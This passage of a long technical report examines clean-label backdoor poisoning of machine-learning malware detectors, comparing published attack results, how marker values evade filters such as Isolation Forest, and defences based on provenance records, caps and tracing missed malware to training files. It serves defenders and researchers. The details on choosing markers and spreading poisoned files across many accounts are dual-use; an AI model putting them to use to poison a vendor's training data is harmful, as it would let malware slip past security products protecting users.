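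This restriction weakened the attack considerably. Severi and colleagues describe the loss as slight and say that the 17-feature attack on LightGBM at a 2% poison rate was comparable to the unrestricted attack at 1%, but their own tests of defences show a larger loss. At a 1% rate, before any defence was applied, LightGBM still detected 55.8% of malware carrying the most effective 17-feature marker and 83.2% of malware carrying one made of familiar values. When the attacker could choose any features, a 16-feature marker reduced detection to 0.02%. Shapira and colleagues also judged the 2021 attack "far less effective" under real-world constraints, although they were presenting a competing method. A defender who wants one figure for a capable attacker on Windows files should assume that about half the marked malware will be detected, rather than rely on the near-zero results from the unrestricted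 tests.

### What the attacker can do without the model or the data

An attacker without access to the vendor's model can train a substitute that uses the same features and use it to choose the marker. Severi and colleagues tested this with LightGBM as the substitute for the neural network, and the reverse. They also tested an attacker with only 20% of the training data and another who could only query the model and see its output. The table compares these results with those for an attacker with full knowledge but only 17 features.

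| What the attacker had | Classifier attacked | Poison rate | Accuracy on marked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model, all features | LightGBM | 1% | about 18% |
| 20% of the training data, all features | LightGBM | 1% | about 4 points from the result with all the data |
| Full knowledge, 17 features | LightGBM | 1% | 55.8% |
| Queries only, 17 features | LightGBM | 1% | 44.62% |
| Substitute model, 17 features | LightGBM | not stated | 54.53% |
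| Substitute model, 17 features | Neural network | not stated | 56.76% |
| Substitute model, 20% of the data, 17 features, familiar values | LightGBM | 1% | about 89% |
| The same | LightGBM | 4% | about 60% |

Having only a fifth of the training files hardly hindered the attacker, because that was still 120,000 examples, enough to learn which features mattered. Anyone can assemble a collection of that size from public sources, so a vendor gains little by keeping its exact training set secret.

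Keeping the model secret added little protection once the attacker was limited to 17 features. Accuracy on marked malware was between about 45% and 57% whether the attacker knew the model, queried it or used a substitute. In the table, the attacker with query access even did better than the one with full knowledge, although Severi and colleagues describe query access as the slightly weaker position. The order of these results is not reliable, because the figures come from separate sets of runs and the poison rate for the substitute-model attack is missing.

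An attacker who can only query the model needs a great deal of computing time to estimate feature attributions from its answers. A vendor can make this harder by limiting the number of queries and returning a verdict instead of a score. But verdicts are enough to train a substitute model. In MITRE's Kaspersky exercise, the researchers scanned their own collection of files with the product and used its verdicts as labels to train their own model. Limits on queries are therefore useful against evasion but a weak defence against poisoning.

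The last two rows are the most encouraging for a defender. An attacker under all the restrictions at once, who also chose familiar values to escape notice, lowered accuracy by only about 11 points at a 1% poison rate. At 4%, the loss was about 40 points, but a 4% rate requires 400,000 poisoned files in a training set of 10 million.

### Whether marked files still work

A backdoor is useless if the marker breaks the malware or makes benign programs look malicious. Severi and colleagues tried to add two 17-feature markers, one built for LightGBM and one for the neural network, separately to 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs. They then ran the files for up to two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing what a program does.

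Some files couldn't be marked, mostly because they were already too large. Every benign file that could be marked kept its benign verdict, and the marker changed none of the benign labels from two commercial antivirus engines. Of the marked malware, 61% to 66% still showed malicious behaviour. The sandbox had recognised only 93 of the 100 malicious files before marking, so a few of the apparent failures may be detection errors. Overall, the attacker could use up to 75% of the benign files and 47% of the malware.

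These losses are not a serious obstacle for an attacker. At a 75% success rate, they need about 8,000 ordinary benign programs to produce 6,000 poisoned ones, and they could also write programs to suit the marker. They can also test each malware file before releasing it and discard those that fail. Losses would be greater across a random collection of malware. If 47% of it still works after marking and the classifier misses 55% of those files, as in the query-access test, only about a quarter of the collection would both work and evade detection, assuming the two are unrelated.

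The sandbox test shows that the marked benign programs did nothing malicious, so their labels are still correct, but not that they all still work. This doesn't matter for poisoning a feed, because nobody has to use the programs.

### PDF files and Android apps

The same approach worked on other file types, with markers of 30 features made of familiar values. On the Contagio PDF files, the target was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. At a 1.5% poison rate, or at most 150 of the dataset's 10,000 files, the model detected an average of 21.09% of marked malware. Results over 50 runs varied widely at lower poison rates. Severi and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to faults in their editing software that left fewer usable files.

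On the Drebin Android apps, the target was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features. The attacker could only add features to an app, and chose the marker using a LightGBM model as a substitute for the target. At a 2% poison rate, which is at most about 2,600 apps, accuracy on marked malware fell to 42.9%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.03%, and the false positive rate by less than 0.08%.

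The PDF and Android attackers could change features only in ways that kept the file working, and the Android attacker had no access to the target model. Their results are therefore better evidence of practical risk than the unrestricted Windows results, but they come from small, old datasets. A vendor that trains PDF or Android detectors on millions of files can't assume the same percentages apply.

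### How often the classifier is retrained

Each retraining gives poisoned files another chance to take effect, as Utomo and colleagues warned, but it also lets the vendor leave them out. Which effect matters more depends on how long files stay in the training set. If the vendor never discards old files, a single successful campaign affects every later version of the classifier until someone finds the poisoned files. If the vendor trains only on the past year's files, the attacker has to keep submitting new poisoned files.

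An attacker could keep up such a supply without uploading a conspicuous number of files. For a training set of 10 million files collected over a year, 100,000 poisoned files come to about 274 a day. Shapira and colleagues put uploads to public databases such as VirusTotal at millions a day. McAfee noticed the ransomware variants because many arrived within a short time, but a vendor who watches only for surges would miss a campaign spread over months.

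A waiting period before training, such as the 30 days in EMBER2024, gives analysts time to examine new files, but it doesn't remove clean-label poison. Severi and colleagues didn't test how repeated retraining affects a backdoor, so a vendor can't use their results to estimate how quickly one would fade once the attacker stopped. Rapid retraining is most useful after poisoning is discovered, when the vendor needs to ship a clean classifier and has records of which files came from the same source.

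### Why no confirmed case has come to light

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a marker backdoor in a deployed malware detector. Recent news on backdoors includes laboratory work on other kinds of model, such as the attack on image models described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026). That attack activates only after a user adapts the model to a new task, and six published defences failed to identify or repair most of the poisoned models.

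The lack of reported backdoors is weak evidence that malware detectors are clean. Microsoft learned of the altered printer files in 2013 because many customers called about a false alarm. Customers of a detector with a marker backdoor could notice only that it missed some malware, which happens with every product.

A vendor who suspects poisoning needs to do a lot of work to confirm it. Analysts have to find the pattern that the missed files share, look for benign training files with the same pattern, retrain without them, and see whether the verdicts change. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the training data and the original model. Vendors who do it have little commercial reason to publish the result.

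Another possibility is that few attackers have tried. The researchers in MITRE's Cylance and Kaspersky exercises got malware past deployed products without tampering with the training data. Criminals who can do the same have little need to plant thousands of files and wait for the next retraining, even if poisoning would work well.

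## Why poisoned files are hard to find in training data

To remove a backdoor at its source, a vendor has to find the poisoned files among all the files labelled benign. Vendors usually check training data for wrong labels, dangerous programs and duplicates, and also test the finished classifier's accuracy. A clean-label attack barely affects the results of these checks.

### What the usual checks measure

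A label audit checks each file's label against a second source, such as newer antivirus signatures or a sandbox. Poisoned files pass this check, as they did in the sandbox and antivirus tests by Severi and colleagues, because they really are harmless and are labelled as such. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of work on images, likewise concludes that clean-label poisoning defeats simple label checks. It suggests that defenders examine how a trained model represents the data internally.

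Removing duplicates doesn't help either, because each poisoned file starts out as a different program and so has its own hash. Comparing whole feature vectors catches little more, because a marker of 17 features leaves EMBER's other 2,334 features free to vary. Severi and colleagues ran Isolation Forest, a filter that flags unusual files, on all the features. It found about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files and none of the poisoned Android apps.

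Accuracy on ordinary test files is a very poor indicator of how dangerous a backdoored classifier is. On EMBER 2018, Utomo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of marker values and poisoned files. Attack success ranged from 5.81% to 98.87%, while accuracy on ordinary test files stayed between 97.59% and 97.99%. The combination with the highest attack success also had the second-highest accuracy on ordinary test files.

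The remaining option is to inspect files by hand. At a 1% poison rate, an analyst who draws 300 files at random from the training set can expect three poisoned ones, and has a 95% chance of drawing at least one. But each poisoned file is a real benign program that looks normal on its own. The analyst can find the marker only by comparing files, because it is a set of values that the poisoned files share. The 300 files form 44,850 pairs, and if three files are poisoned, only three of those pairs consist of two poisoned files. The analyst doesn't know which features to compare, and many other pairs also have values in common.

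Lower poison rates make sampling impractical. At the 0.005% rate that Tian and colleagues used against a neural network, an analyst would have to draw 20,000 files to expect one poisoned file, and 40,000 to expect two to compare.

A better check is to run the previous classifier on new files labelled benign and examine those it calls malware. Severi and colleagues found that this would expose some markers. When the attacker could change any feature, a clean neural network often classified nearly all marked benign files as malware. Thousands of these errors at once would give a vendor good reason to investigate. But markers made of familiar values changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, and LightGBM's accuracy also changed very little. The check also requires the previous classifier to be clean, which a vendor can't assume if the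 attacker has been active for some time.

### Benign software forms dense groups of its own

Poisoned files all have the same values on the marker's features, and a defender could look for this, but many groups of ordinary programs also share feature values. Installers built with the same toolkit contain the same start-up code and differ mainly in the files packed inside them. Programs that include the same library tend to import the same system functions. Programs built with a compiler's default settings have the same values on the features those settings control.

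Suppose one popular toolkit produced 6,000 of the installers in a training set of 600,000 files. These installers are all benign, have the same values for several features, and differ in most other respects. The same would be true of 6,000 poisoned files, so a search for tight groups of benign files would find both.

Benign software comes from so many sources that groups like this are common. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) collected 32-bit programs by installing all the community-maintained packages from Chocolatey on a clean Windows 10 machine. Removing files with more than three antivirus detections left 16,611, signed by over 1,400 publishers. That is about 12 files per publisher on average, and files from one publisher often share tools and libraries. A vendor that trains on tens of millions of files will have far more such groups than its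 analysts could investigate.

Compile timestamps show how untidy real software can be. This field is supposed to record when a developer built the program. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, examined it in EMBER2024 and called a timestamp obviously bad if it met any of these conditions:

- it was zero;
- it fell before 1995, or in 2030 or later;
- it was more than a day later than the file's first submission;
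- exactly the same value, to the second, occurred at least 1,000 times in the collection.

About 24% of the 1.17 million benign training files and 45% of the malicious ones met at least one condition. The share of benign files with a heavily repeated timestamp is therefore at most about 24%, and may be much lower.

Raff and Kapoor mention two innocent reasons why files may have odd or repeated timestamps. Some build tools replace the date with a fixed or computed value, so that building the same program twice produces identical files. Some developers compile on a virtual machine that they restore to the same saved state each time, which also resets its clock. An identical compile time helped McAfee connect the ransomware variants in MITRE's catalogue, but looking for repeated compile times in a large collection of benign software would produce many false leads.

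In 2021, Severi and colleagues similarly concluded that the attack was extremely hard to defend against, partly because dense regions also occur naturally in a diverse set of benign programs.

### Why a planted pattern can look like a natural feature

Many filters for poisoned data borrow from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from contaminated data. In the standard problem, most of the points come from a distribution of known general shape, such as a bell curve, and an attacker chooses the rest. Knowing the shape lets a statistician identify points that don't belong. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nobody has a formal description of how images are distributed, and that without further assumptions, nothing distinguishes a planted pattern from a feature that was already in the data.

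Two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, support this argument. In one, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is right, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag the picture.

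The other demonstration used training data that nobody had tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph still made the classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", just as a backdoor trigger would.

Two malware-detection vendors could have identical training sets, each including 3,000 benign files that share the same eight feature values. Suppose the first vendor's files come from a popular installer toolkit, while an attacker made the second vendor's. A filter that uses only feature vectors and labels receives the same input from both vendors, so it has to treat the files the same way. If it deletes them, the first vendor loses good training data, and if it keeps them, the second vendor ships a backdoor. No filter limited to this input can tell the two cases apart, so the vendors need either more information, such as who submitted the files, or an assumption about how poisoned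 files differ from others.

The argument rules out a method that works against every possible attack, but particular attacks can still be easy to detect, such as those that use unusual values and so produce unusual files. Arguably, the origin of a pattern also matters less than its effect. If a marker made of familiar values gets malware past even a clean classifier, as it did in tests by Tian and colleagues, a vendor would want to fix that weakness whether or not anyone had planted it.

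Khaddaj and colleagues build their own defence on a version of this idea. They assume that the marker is the strongest feature in the data, where strength means how much one more training example with a feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. If g(k) is the average output on such examples when the training set contains k of them, the strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

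If another feature were stronger than the marker, it would make a better backdoor, and the defender should worry about it first.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption under eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and estimated the marker's strength, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. In seven cases, the estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In the eighth, the figure was only 0.609. That attack poisoned 5% of the images, so each half already contained so many that one more made no difference to the model. When they used random subsets of 30% instead, the figure rose to 0.993. A large attack can therefore look weak if the defender measures the marker's strength on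 subsets that already contain too many poisoned files. They did not test the idea on malware.

Khaddaj and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind other defences and explain how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in a neural network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Others assume that the marker is small or simple, but the hats are neither. A third group assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption. Certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result, assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt this for real data because many useful features occur in only a few examples. The same doubt applies to benign software,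 which includes many custom programs.

### Assumptions a malware defender can make

A malware vendor knows some things about an attack that a defender of an image classifier may not. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) bases a defence on three assumptions. The table lists them and when each would fail, as far as the results so far suggest.

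| Assumption | Why it is reasonable | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All poisoned files have benign labels | The attacker can't control the labels | Antivirus engines miss marked malware |
| The marker uses features that matter to the classifier | Markers on unimportant features have usually had little effect | Very rare values make the classifier rely on a feature it hardly used before |
| Poisoned files form small groups, and the largest group is clean | The attacker wants to submit few files, and the marker makes them alike | Familiar values place the poisoned files inside a large natural group |

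The first assumption is the safest. It lets the defender treat the malicious files as free of poison and search only the benign ones, which make up half of a balanced training set.

The second assumption lets a defender examine far fewer features. In their 2024 work on Windows files, Severi and colleagues cut about 2,300 features to the 16 most important. With thousands of unrelated features removed, the shared values are easier to see. However, a list of important features drawn up from ordinary data might leave out those used by markers with very rare values, like the markers of Tian and colleagues.

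The third assumption still leaves the defender with many groups to consider. In one experiment on network traffic, the 2024 method divided the benign data into about 700 groups. The researchers trained a model on the largest group and the malicious data, then looked at the 20 groups it predicted worst. One consisted of poisoned data, and the other 19 were clean. A small, unusual group is therefore worth investigating but isn't necessarily poisoned.

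Many defences from image recognition also assume that the defender has clean data for comparison. Severi and colleagues made this assumption in 2021, reasoning that security companies often have trusted internal sources. The 2024 paper drops it because only experts can confirm that nobody has tampered with a program, and their time is expensive. The clean set would also have to resemble the training data, and a vendor with enough vetted programs to match its variety would need an outside feed much less.

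### How the marker's values change what a filter finds

An attacker can undermine the third assumption by choosing different values for the same features. In an October 2026 study, Utomo and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They fixed the marker's features for each dataset (17 for EMBER 2018 and 19 for the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024) and compared eight ways of setting the values. They used only features an attacker could plausibly control in a real program.

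The researchers trained LightGBM on a balanced fifth of each labelled training set, or 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and 208,000 from EMBER 2024. At a 1% poison rate, 1,200 and 2,080 of these files were poisoned. They ran every combination three times and tested the classifiers on the full test sets. To see which attacks a filter would catch, they applied Isolation Forest to the 32 most important features and measured poison recall, the share of poisoned files it flagged.

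The table gives averages for five of the eight markers, all planted in benign files that resemble malware. The two compromise markers use less conspicuous values than the rare-value marker but are meant to keep more of its effect than fully typical values would.

| Marker values | EMBER 2018: attack success | EMBER 2018: poison recall | EMBER 2024: attack success | EMBER 2024: poison recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
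| Rare | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
| Familiar, as in 2021 | 86.86% | 0% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
| Compromise A | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Compromise B | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
| Typical of benign programs | 42.66% | 0% | 67.19% | 0% |

The rare-value marker was almost perfect as an attack but useless against a vendor with this filter, which found every poisoned file. Compromise A's attack success on EMBER 2018 was about four points lower, but the filter found only about 76 of its 1,200 poisoned files. The remaining 1,124 would still make up over 0.9% of the training set.

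Utomo and colleagues single out the two compromise markers as giving an attacker the best balance between attack success and avoiding detection. The familiar-value marker from 2021 deserves as much attention from defenders. On EMBER 2018, it succeeded more often than compromise B and was harder to detect, with none of its poisoned files found. On EMBER 2024, compromise B succeeded far more often.

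Two other filters gave less extreme results. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, found 64% to 77% of the poisoned files for two of the most conspicuous markers and 27% to 44% for the compromise markers. Spectral Signature, which looks for a direction in the data that poisoned files share, found 59% to 98% for the same two conspicuous markers and 1% to 10% for the compromise markers. HDBSCAN did best on the compromise markers but still missed more than half of the poisoned files.

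The choice of benign files mattered even more for attack success. On EMBER 2024, the rare-value marker's success rate rose from about 16% with random files to 99% with malware-like ones. All eight markers showed a large gap, succeeding at most 17.5% of the time with random files and at least 67% with malware-like ones. Random files lowered success less on EMBER 2018, where four of the eight markers still exceeded 60% with them.

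These results affect how much protection a vendor should expect from limits on what an attacker can change. In the 2021 tests with 17 features, LightGBM still caught about half of the marked malware, but those attacks used randomly chosen benign files. With malware-like files and the same number of features, Utomo and colleagues reached 87% to 99% attack success on EMBER 2018 with six of their eight markers. One half is therefore too high an estimate of how much marked malware a detector will catch when the attacker selects files carefully.

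Malware-like files did not consistently make the poisoning easier or harder to filter out. For compromise A on EMBER 2018, Isolation Forest found 26.33% of the poisoned files when they were random and 6.33% when they were malware-like. On EMBER 2024, the share rose from 22.79% with random files to 29.09% with malware-like ones. The filter found all the files with the rare-value marker in each case.

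Some of the averages come from runs with very different results. Attack success for compromise B on EMBER 2018 had a standard deviation of 18.94 points over three runs, so its exact position in the table means little. The difference in poison recall between rare and less conspicuous values is much more reliable because it appeared on both datasets and with all three filters.

The study has other limits. Utomo and colleagues changed feature vectors rather than building working programs with these markers, so some combinations may be impossible in practice. They simulated an attacker who could study the original training data and a clean model trained on it. They tested only LightGBM and three standard filters with one group of settings each, and the published tables don't show how many good files the filters removed. They also didn't retrain the classifiers after filtering. A poison recall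 of 6.33% probably leaves the backdoor intact, but the study doesn't show whether removing 90% of the poisoned files would stop the attack.

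## Recording and using the origin of training files

A file's origin may help distinguish files built with a popular installer toolkit from poisoned ones, even when their feature values are the same. If 3,000 similar files arrived over several years from hundreds of software companies, those companies probably use the same toolkit. If the files came from four accounts opened in the same month, an analyst should look at them first. A vendor has to record this information when the files arrive, because most of it is hard to reconstruct later.

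### What to record at intake

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file has not changed since the vendor recorded it | Whether the file was harmless or unmarked when it arrived |
| Submitter | Which account or supplier delivered the file | Who wrote the program, or who controls the account |
| First-seen date | The file existed by that date | When someone built it |
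| Code signature and publisher | Someone with the publisher's secret key signed the program | Whether the publisher knew, or whether its code is free of a marker |
| Prevalence | How many customers' machines have the file | Whether a rare file is suspicious or a common one is unmarked |
| Label history | Which engines flagged the file, and when | Whether a file with a correct benign label carries a marker |
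| Later transformations | What the vendor's own pipeline did to the file | What anyone did to it before intake |

The hash lets the vendor detect tampering between intake and training. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a server after the vendor has filtered its data but before training starts. If the attacker altered existing files, their hashes would no longer match the record. Hashes of individual files don't reveal added files, so the vendor also needs a signed list of everything in the training set. The classifier learns from feature vectors, which an intruder could change without altering the files, so the vendor should hash the vectors too and record which version of the extraction software produced them.

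The records need the same protection. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger, so that people can add entries but can't rewrite old ones unnoticed. When the vendor permanently changes a file or vector, the new version gets its own entry.

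A vendor should record every submitter of a file, not just the first. Honest customers may upload a marked program they downloaded elsewhere, and the full list helps an analyst see that these customers have nothing else in common. Label history also helps after an incident because it shows which label the file had on the day of training, which may differ from its current one.

Prevalence is harder for an attacker to fake, because faking it takes many real machines. The NSA and its partners suggest a similar rule for pictures collected from the web, where a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. A strict version of this rule for programs would exclude the custom software that vendors find hardest to cover. It would also let through a marker in a popular code library, the route that Shapira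 and colleagues described.

### Removing sources that make the classifier worse

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a way to use provenance before training rather than after an incident. They assumed that an attacker controls some sources but not all of them, and that nobody can forge the provenance records. The method needs some trusted data for testing and works as follows:

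1. Choose one provenance field, such as the submitting account, and sort the untrusted data into groups with the same value.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group for good.
5. Repeat with the next group, using whatever data remains.

Testing a whole group at once makes the damage easier to see than testing one example at a time, as earlier methods did. It also takes far fewer training runs, roughly one per source instead of at least one per example.

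Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for vendors without trusted data. It uses half of each group for training and half for testing. To evaluate a group, it removes that group from both halves, so that a source can't influence its own evaluation. They show why both removals matter using a logistic regression with 200 legitimate points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points from the training half moved the decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But accuracy on the test half fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned points in it now counted as errors. Removing those points as well raised accuracy to 93%, and the method correctly identified the bad source.

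The published tests of the trusted-data version are small. They used support vector machines on one synthetic dataset and on images of two handwritten digits. In one synthetic experiment, two of twelve simulated devices supplied 200 poisoned points out of 1,000, which lowered an undefended model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The filter began to help once it had 120 trusted points, and with 280, the model performed almost as well as one trained without poison.

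Mistakes can do a lot of damage because the filter discards whole groups. When each device supplied 50 points and 10% of the devices were compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43%. Perfect removal of the poison would have raised it to 93.06%. A vendor that groups files by publisher runs the same risk, because removing a large publisher could discard thousands of good files.

### Why a backdoor passes the test

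Baracaldo and colleagues designed the filter against attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, which a marker backdoor barely affects. At the rate in the earlier example, a trusted test set with 10,000 malicious files would contain about two that carry the marker by chance, so removing all the poison would correct about two verdicts at most. Two training runs on slightly different data could differ by more than that. Since the rule removes a group if doing so improves accuracy at all, which sources the vendor kept would depend largely on chance.

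The comparison should instead measure how well the classifier detects marked malware when trained with and without each source. However, the vendor doesn't know the marker. One possible but untested substitute is to find the feature values that are much more common in one source's files than in other benign files, put them into the vectors of known malware, and see whether detection falls only when the training set includes that source. This would also flag some honest sources, because a classifier can learn the same kind of shortcut from an installer toolkit.

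Even with the right measure, the result depends on how the attacker spreads the files. Suppose 6,000 poisoned files make up 1% of a training set of 600,000, and compare an attacker who uses three accounts with one who uses 3,000:

| | 3 accounts | 3,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files per account | 2,000 | 2 |
| Each account's share of the 300,000 benign files | 0.67% | 0.0007% |
| Poisoned files left after removing one account | 4,000 | 5,998 |

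In Severi and colleagues' tests of an eight-feature marker on LightGBM, the classifier detected 2.8% of marked malware with all 6,000 files and 10.1% with 3,000. Removing one of the three accounts would leave the vendor with 4,000 files. Going by these results, detection would rise to somewhere between those two figures, and the analyst might well dismiss the change. Removing one of the 3,000 accounts would have no measurable effect.

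Baracaldo and colleagues mention a variant for future work that starts with trusted data and adds one source at a time. They expected it to work better when much of the untrusted data is poisoned, and it should also work better against backdoors. Two thousand poisoned files in an otherwise clean set of 600,000 would be 0.33%, and the same 2021 results suggest that the classifier would then detect only about 10% to 31% of marked malware, an obvious failure. But two files from one of the 3,000 accounts would probably still have no visible effect on LightGBM.

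### False identities, stolen keys and compromised publishers

The 3,000 accounts may all belong to one person. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang wrote in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that an attacker can inject data into a system trained on user data just by creating an account. Baracaldo and colleagues treated their sources as independent and left collusion between them for later work.

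A vendor can look for links between accounts, such as the same payment method, network address or registration week. If those links join the 3,000 accounts into three clusters, the vendor again has groups of 2,000 files. A patient attacker will avoid obvious links, so it is safer to group files by something that takes money or effort to obtain, such as a verified company or a code-signing certificate.

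Certificates can also mislead, because attackers steal signing keys. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, included drivers validly signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies. An attacker with a large publisher's key could hide poisoned files among thousands of real ones. The vendor's other records can help find them. If a program carries a major publisher's signature but comes from an unrelated account and appears on no customer's machine, the vendor should ask the publisher about it. If the publisher confirms the theft, the vendor can remove the files signed with that key that the publisher doesn't recognise.

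A compromised publisher is a harder case. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a product before the company signed and distributed it. If intruders inserted only a marker, the programs would still have a valid signature, an established publisher and real customers, so every field in the intake record would be accurate even though the files were poisoned. Investigators found the SolarWinds code because it did harm, whereas a marked but harmless program gives nobody a reason to investigate. If the marker came from a shared library, a list of the components in each program could at least connect the affected files.

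### Caps and waiting periods

A cap limits how many benign files one source can contribute to a training set. It forces the attacker to use more identities, so its value depends on how much each identity costs. The next table assumes that the attacker still wants 6,000 files in the training set and pays $50, an invented figure, for each account that can pass the vendor's checks.

| Cap per source | Accounts needed | Cost to the attacker |
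|---|---|---|
| 2,000 files | 3 | $150 |
| 100 | 60 | $3,000 |
| 10 | 600 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | $150,000 |

If accounts are free, an attacker can get around even the tightest cap on files per account by opening more accounts, which takes little more than time. A cap also does little against attacks that need few files. Tian and colleagues backdoored a neural network with 30 files, which an attacker could submit from 15 accounts at two files each.

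Tight caps exclude many programs from honest publishers. The Chocolatey collection discussed earlier had 16,611 programs from over 1,400 publishers. A cap of two per publisher would keep about 2,800 of them, or 17%. A sensible compromise is a high cap for suppliers whose identity the vendor has checked and a low one for anonymous accounts.

NSA and its partners recommend a form of waiting period for sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can edit pages just before a scheduled snapshot. They cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. If the site freezes edits for long enough, reviewers can undo the malicious ones before the snapshot is released. On a threat feed, a wait won't remove clean-label poison, but it gives the vendor time to connect accounts. It also forces the attacker to commit to a marker earlier, when they know less about the classifier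 that will learn it. Requiring accounts to be several months old before their files count makes the attack somewhat harder still.

The delay makes the training data older. With retraining every 30 days and no wait, the newest files are a few hours old when training starts and about 30 days old when the next version replaces the model. A 30-day wait raises those ages to about 30 and 60 days. Joyce and colleagues' classifier still performed well over the 12 weeks after its training data ended, so an extra month should reduce performance only slightly on average, though old models do worst on new malware families.

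The vendor can avoid most of that drawback by delaying only benign files from outside, since a clean-label attacker needs the poisoned files to be labeled benign. New malware can then enter the training set at once. But if a new compiler version appears in malware a month before it appears in the benign training files, the classifier may learn to associate it with malware and raise false alarms on new software. The vendor should therefore compare false alarms on recent programs with and without the delay.

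### Tracing missed malware back to training files

If an attacker gets past these controls, the first evidence may be one piece of malware that the classifier labeled benign. Shan and colleagues developed a method that uses such a file to search for the training files that caused the error. It requires the original model, its training procedure and the complete training set. A vendor that trains only on the past year's files must therefore archive the exact training set behind every version still in use.

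The method has to search for groups of files, because a single poisoned file usually has little effect. It sets aside files that can't have been responsible until only suspect files remain. Each round has three steps.

First, it estimates how each training file influenced the neural network. It does this by calculating how the network's last layer would have to change to give that file an uninformative answer, which for a malware detector is 50% malicious and 50% benign. Files that influenced the network in similar ways require similar changes. Second, it divides the files into two clusters according to these changes.

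The third step tests whether a cluster is innocent. Retraining without it would be slow, so the method continues training the existing network for a while, pushing its answers on the cluster's files towards 50–50 and keeping its answers on all the other files correct. Let F be the original network, F⁻ the one that has "unlearned" the cluster, x the missed malware and y the wrong verdict, benign. The loss ℓ is low when a network is confident in y. The method sets the cluster aside if

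ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

A cluster is innocent if, without it, the network gives the same wrong answer with at least as much confidence. The remaining files go through further rounds until no more clusters pass this test.

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the original network had a loss of 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

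Shan and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, using the 2021 attack with a marker of 128 features. On average, 99.2% of the files the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of all the poisoned files. A search took about 58 minutes on one graphics card. When they adapted Spectral Signature to the same task, only 2.1% of the files it flagged were poisoned, and it found 15.1% of all the poisoned files.

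At those rates, the method would find 5,892 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the example, miss 108 and wrongly flag about 48 innocent files. If the attacker used three accounts, each would have nearly 2,000 flagged files, so the vendor could easily identify the accounts and remove everything they ever submitted, including the 108 missed files. If the attacker used 3,000 accounts, the method would flag at least one file from nearly all of them. But if the 48 innocent files came from 48 different accounts, those accounts would look much like the attacker's, some of which would also have just one flagged file.

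In either case, the vendor should retrain the model and check that it now detects the malware that prompted the search. In a test on face recognition, the poisoned pictures that the method missed had contributed little to the attack. Missed files may matter more with malware, since Tian and colleagues needed only 30 files for their attack.

Most missed malware has nothing to do with poisoning, and the method can help show this too. If neither cluster passes the innocence test in the first round, Shan and colleagues conclude that the error has another cause. They tested this with four evasion attacks and with ordinary mistakes on all five datasets, including EMBER, and never wrongly attributed an error to poisoning.

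The method depends on the gradients of a neural network, so a vendor that uses LightGBM would need another way to estimate each file's influence. Attempts to mislead the search reduced its accuracy only slightly in tests on images, but most of them were not tested on malware. Shan and colleagues warn of false flags, where an attacker designs the missed file so that the search blames an innocent supplier. They advise having a person confirm the result before the vendor takes any lasting action.

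In their experiment on EMBER, they identified poisoned files but not the people or accounts that supplied them. They call reliable provenance for this purpose an open problem. Baracaldo and colleagues used information on sources but did not test backdoors or malware. Neither study shows how well provenance records work against a malware backdoor, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. A convincing test would need real submission histories, including shared accounts, resold files and missing entries.

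### What official guidance recommends

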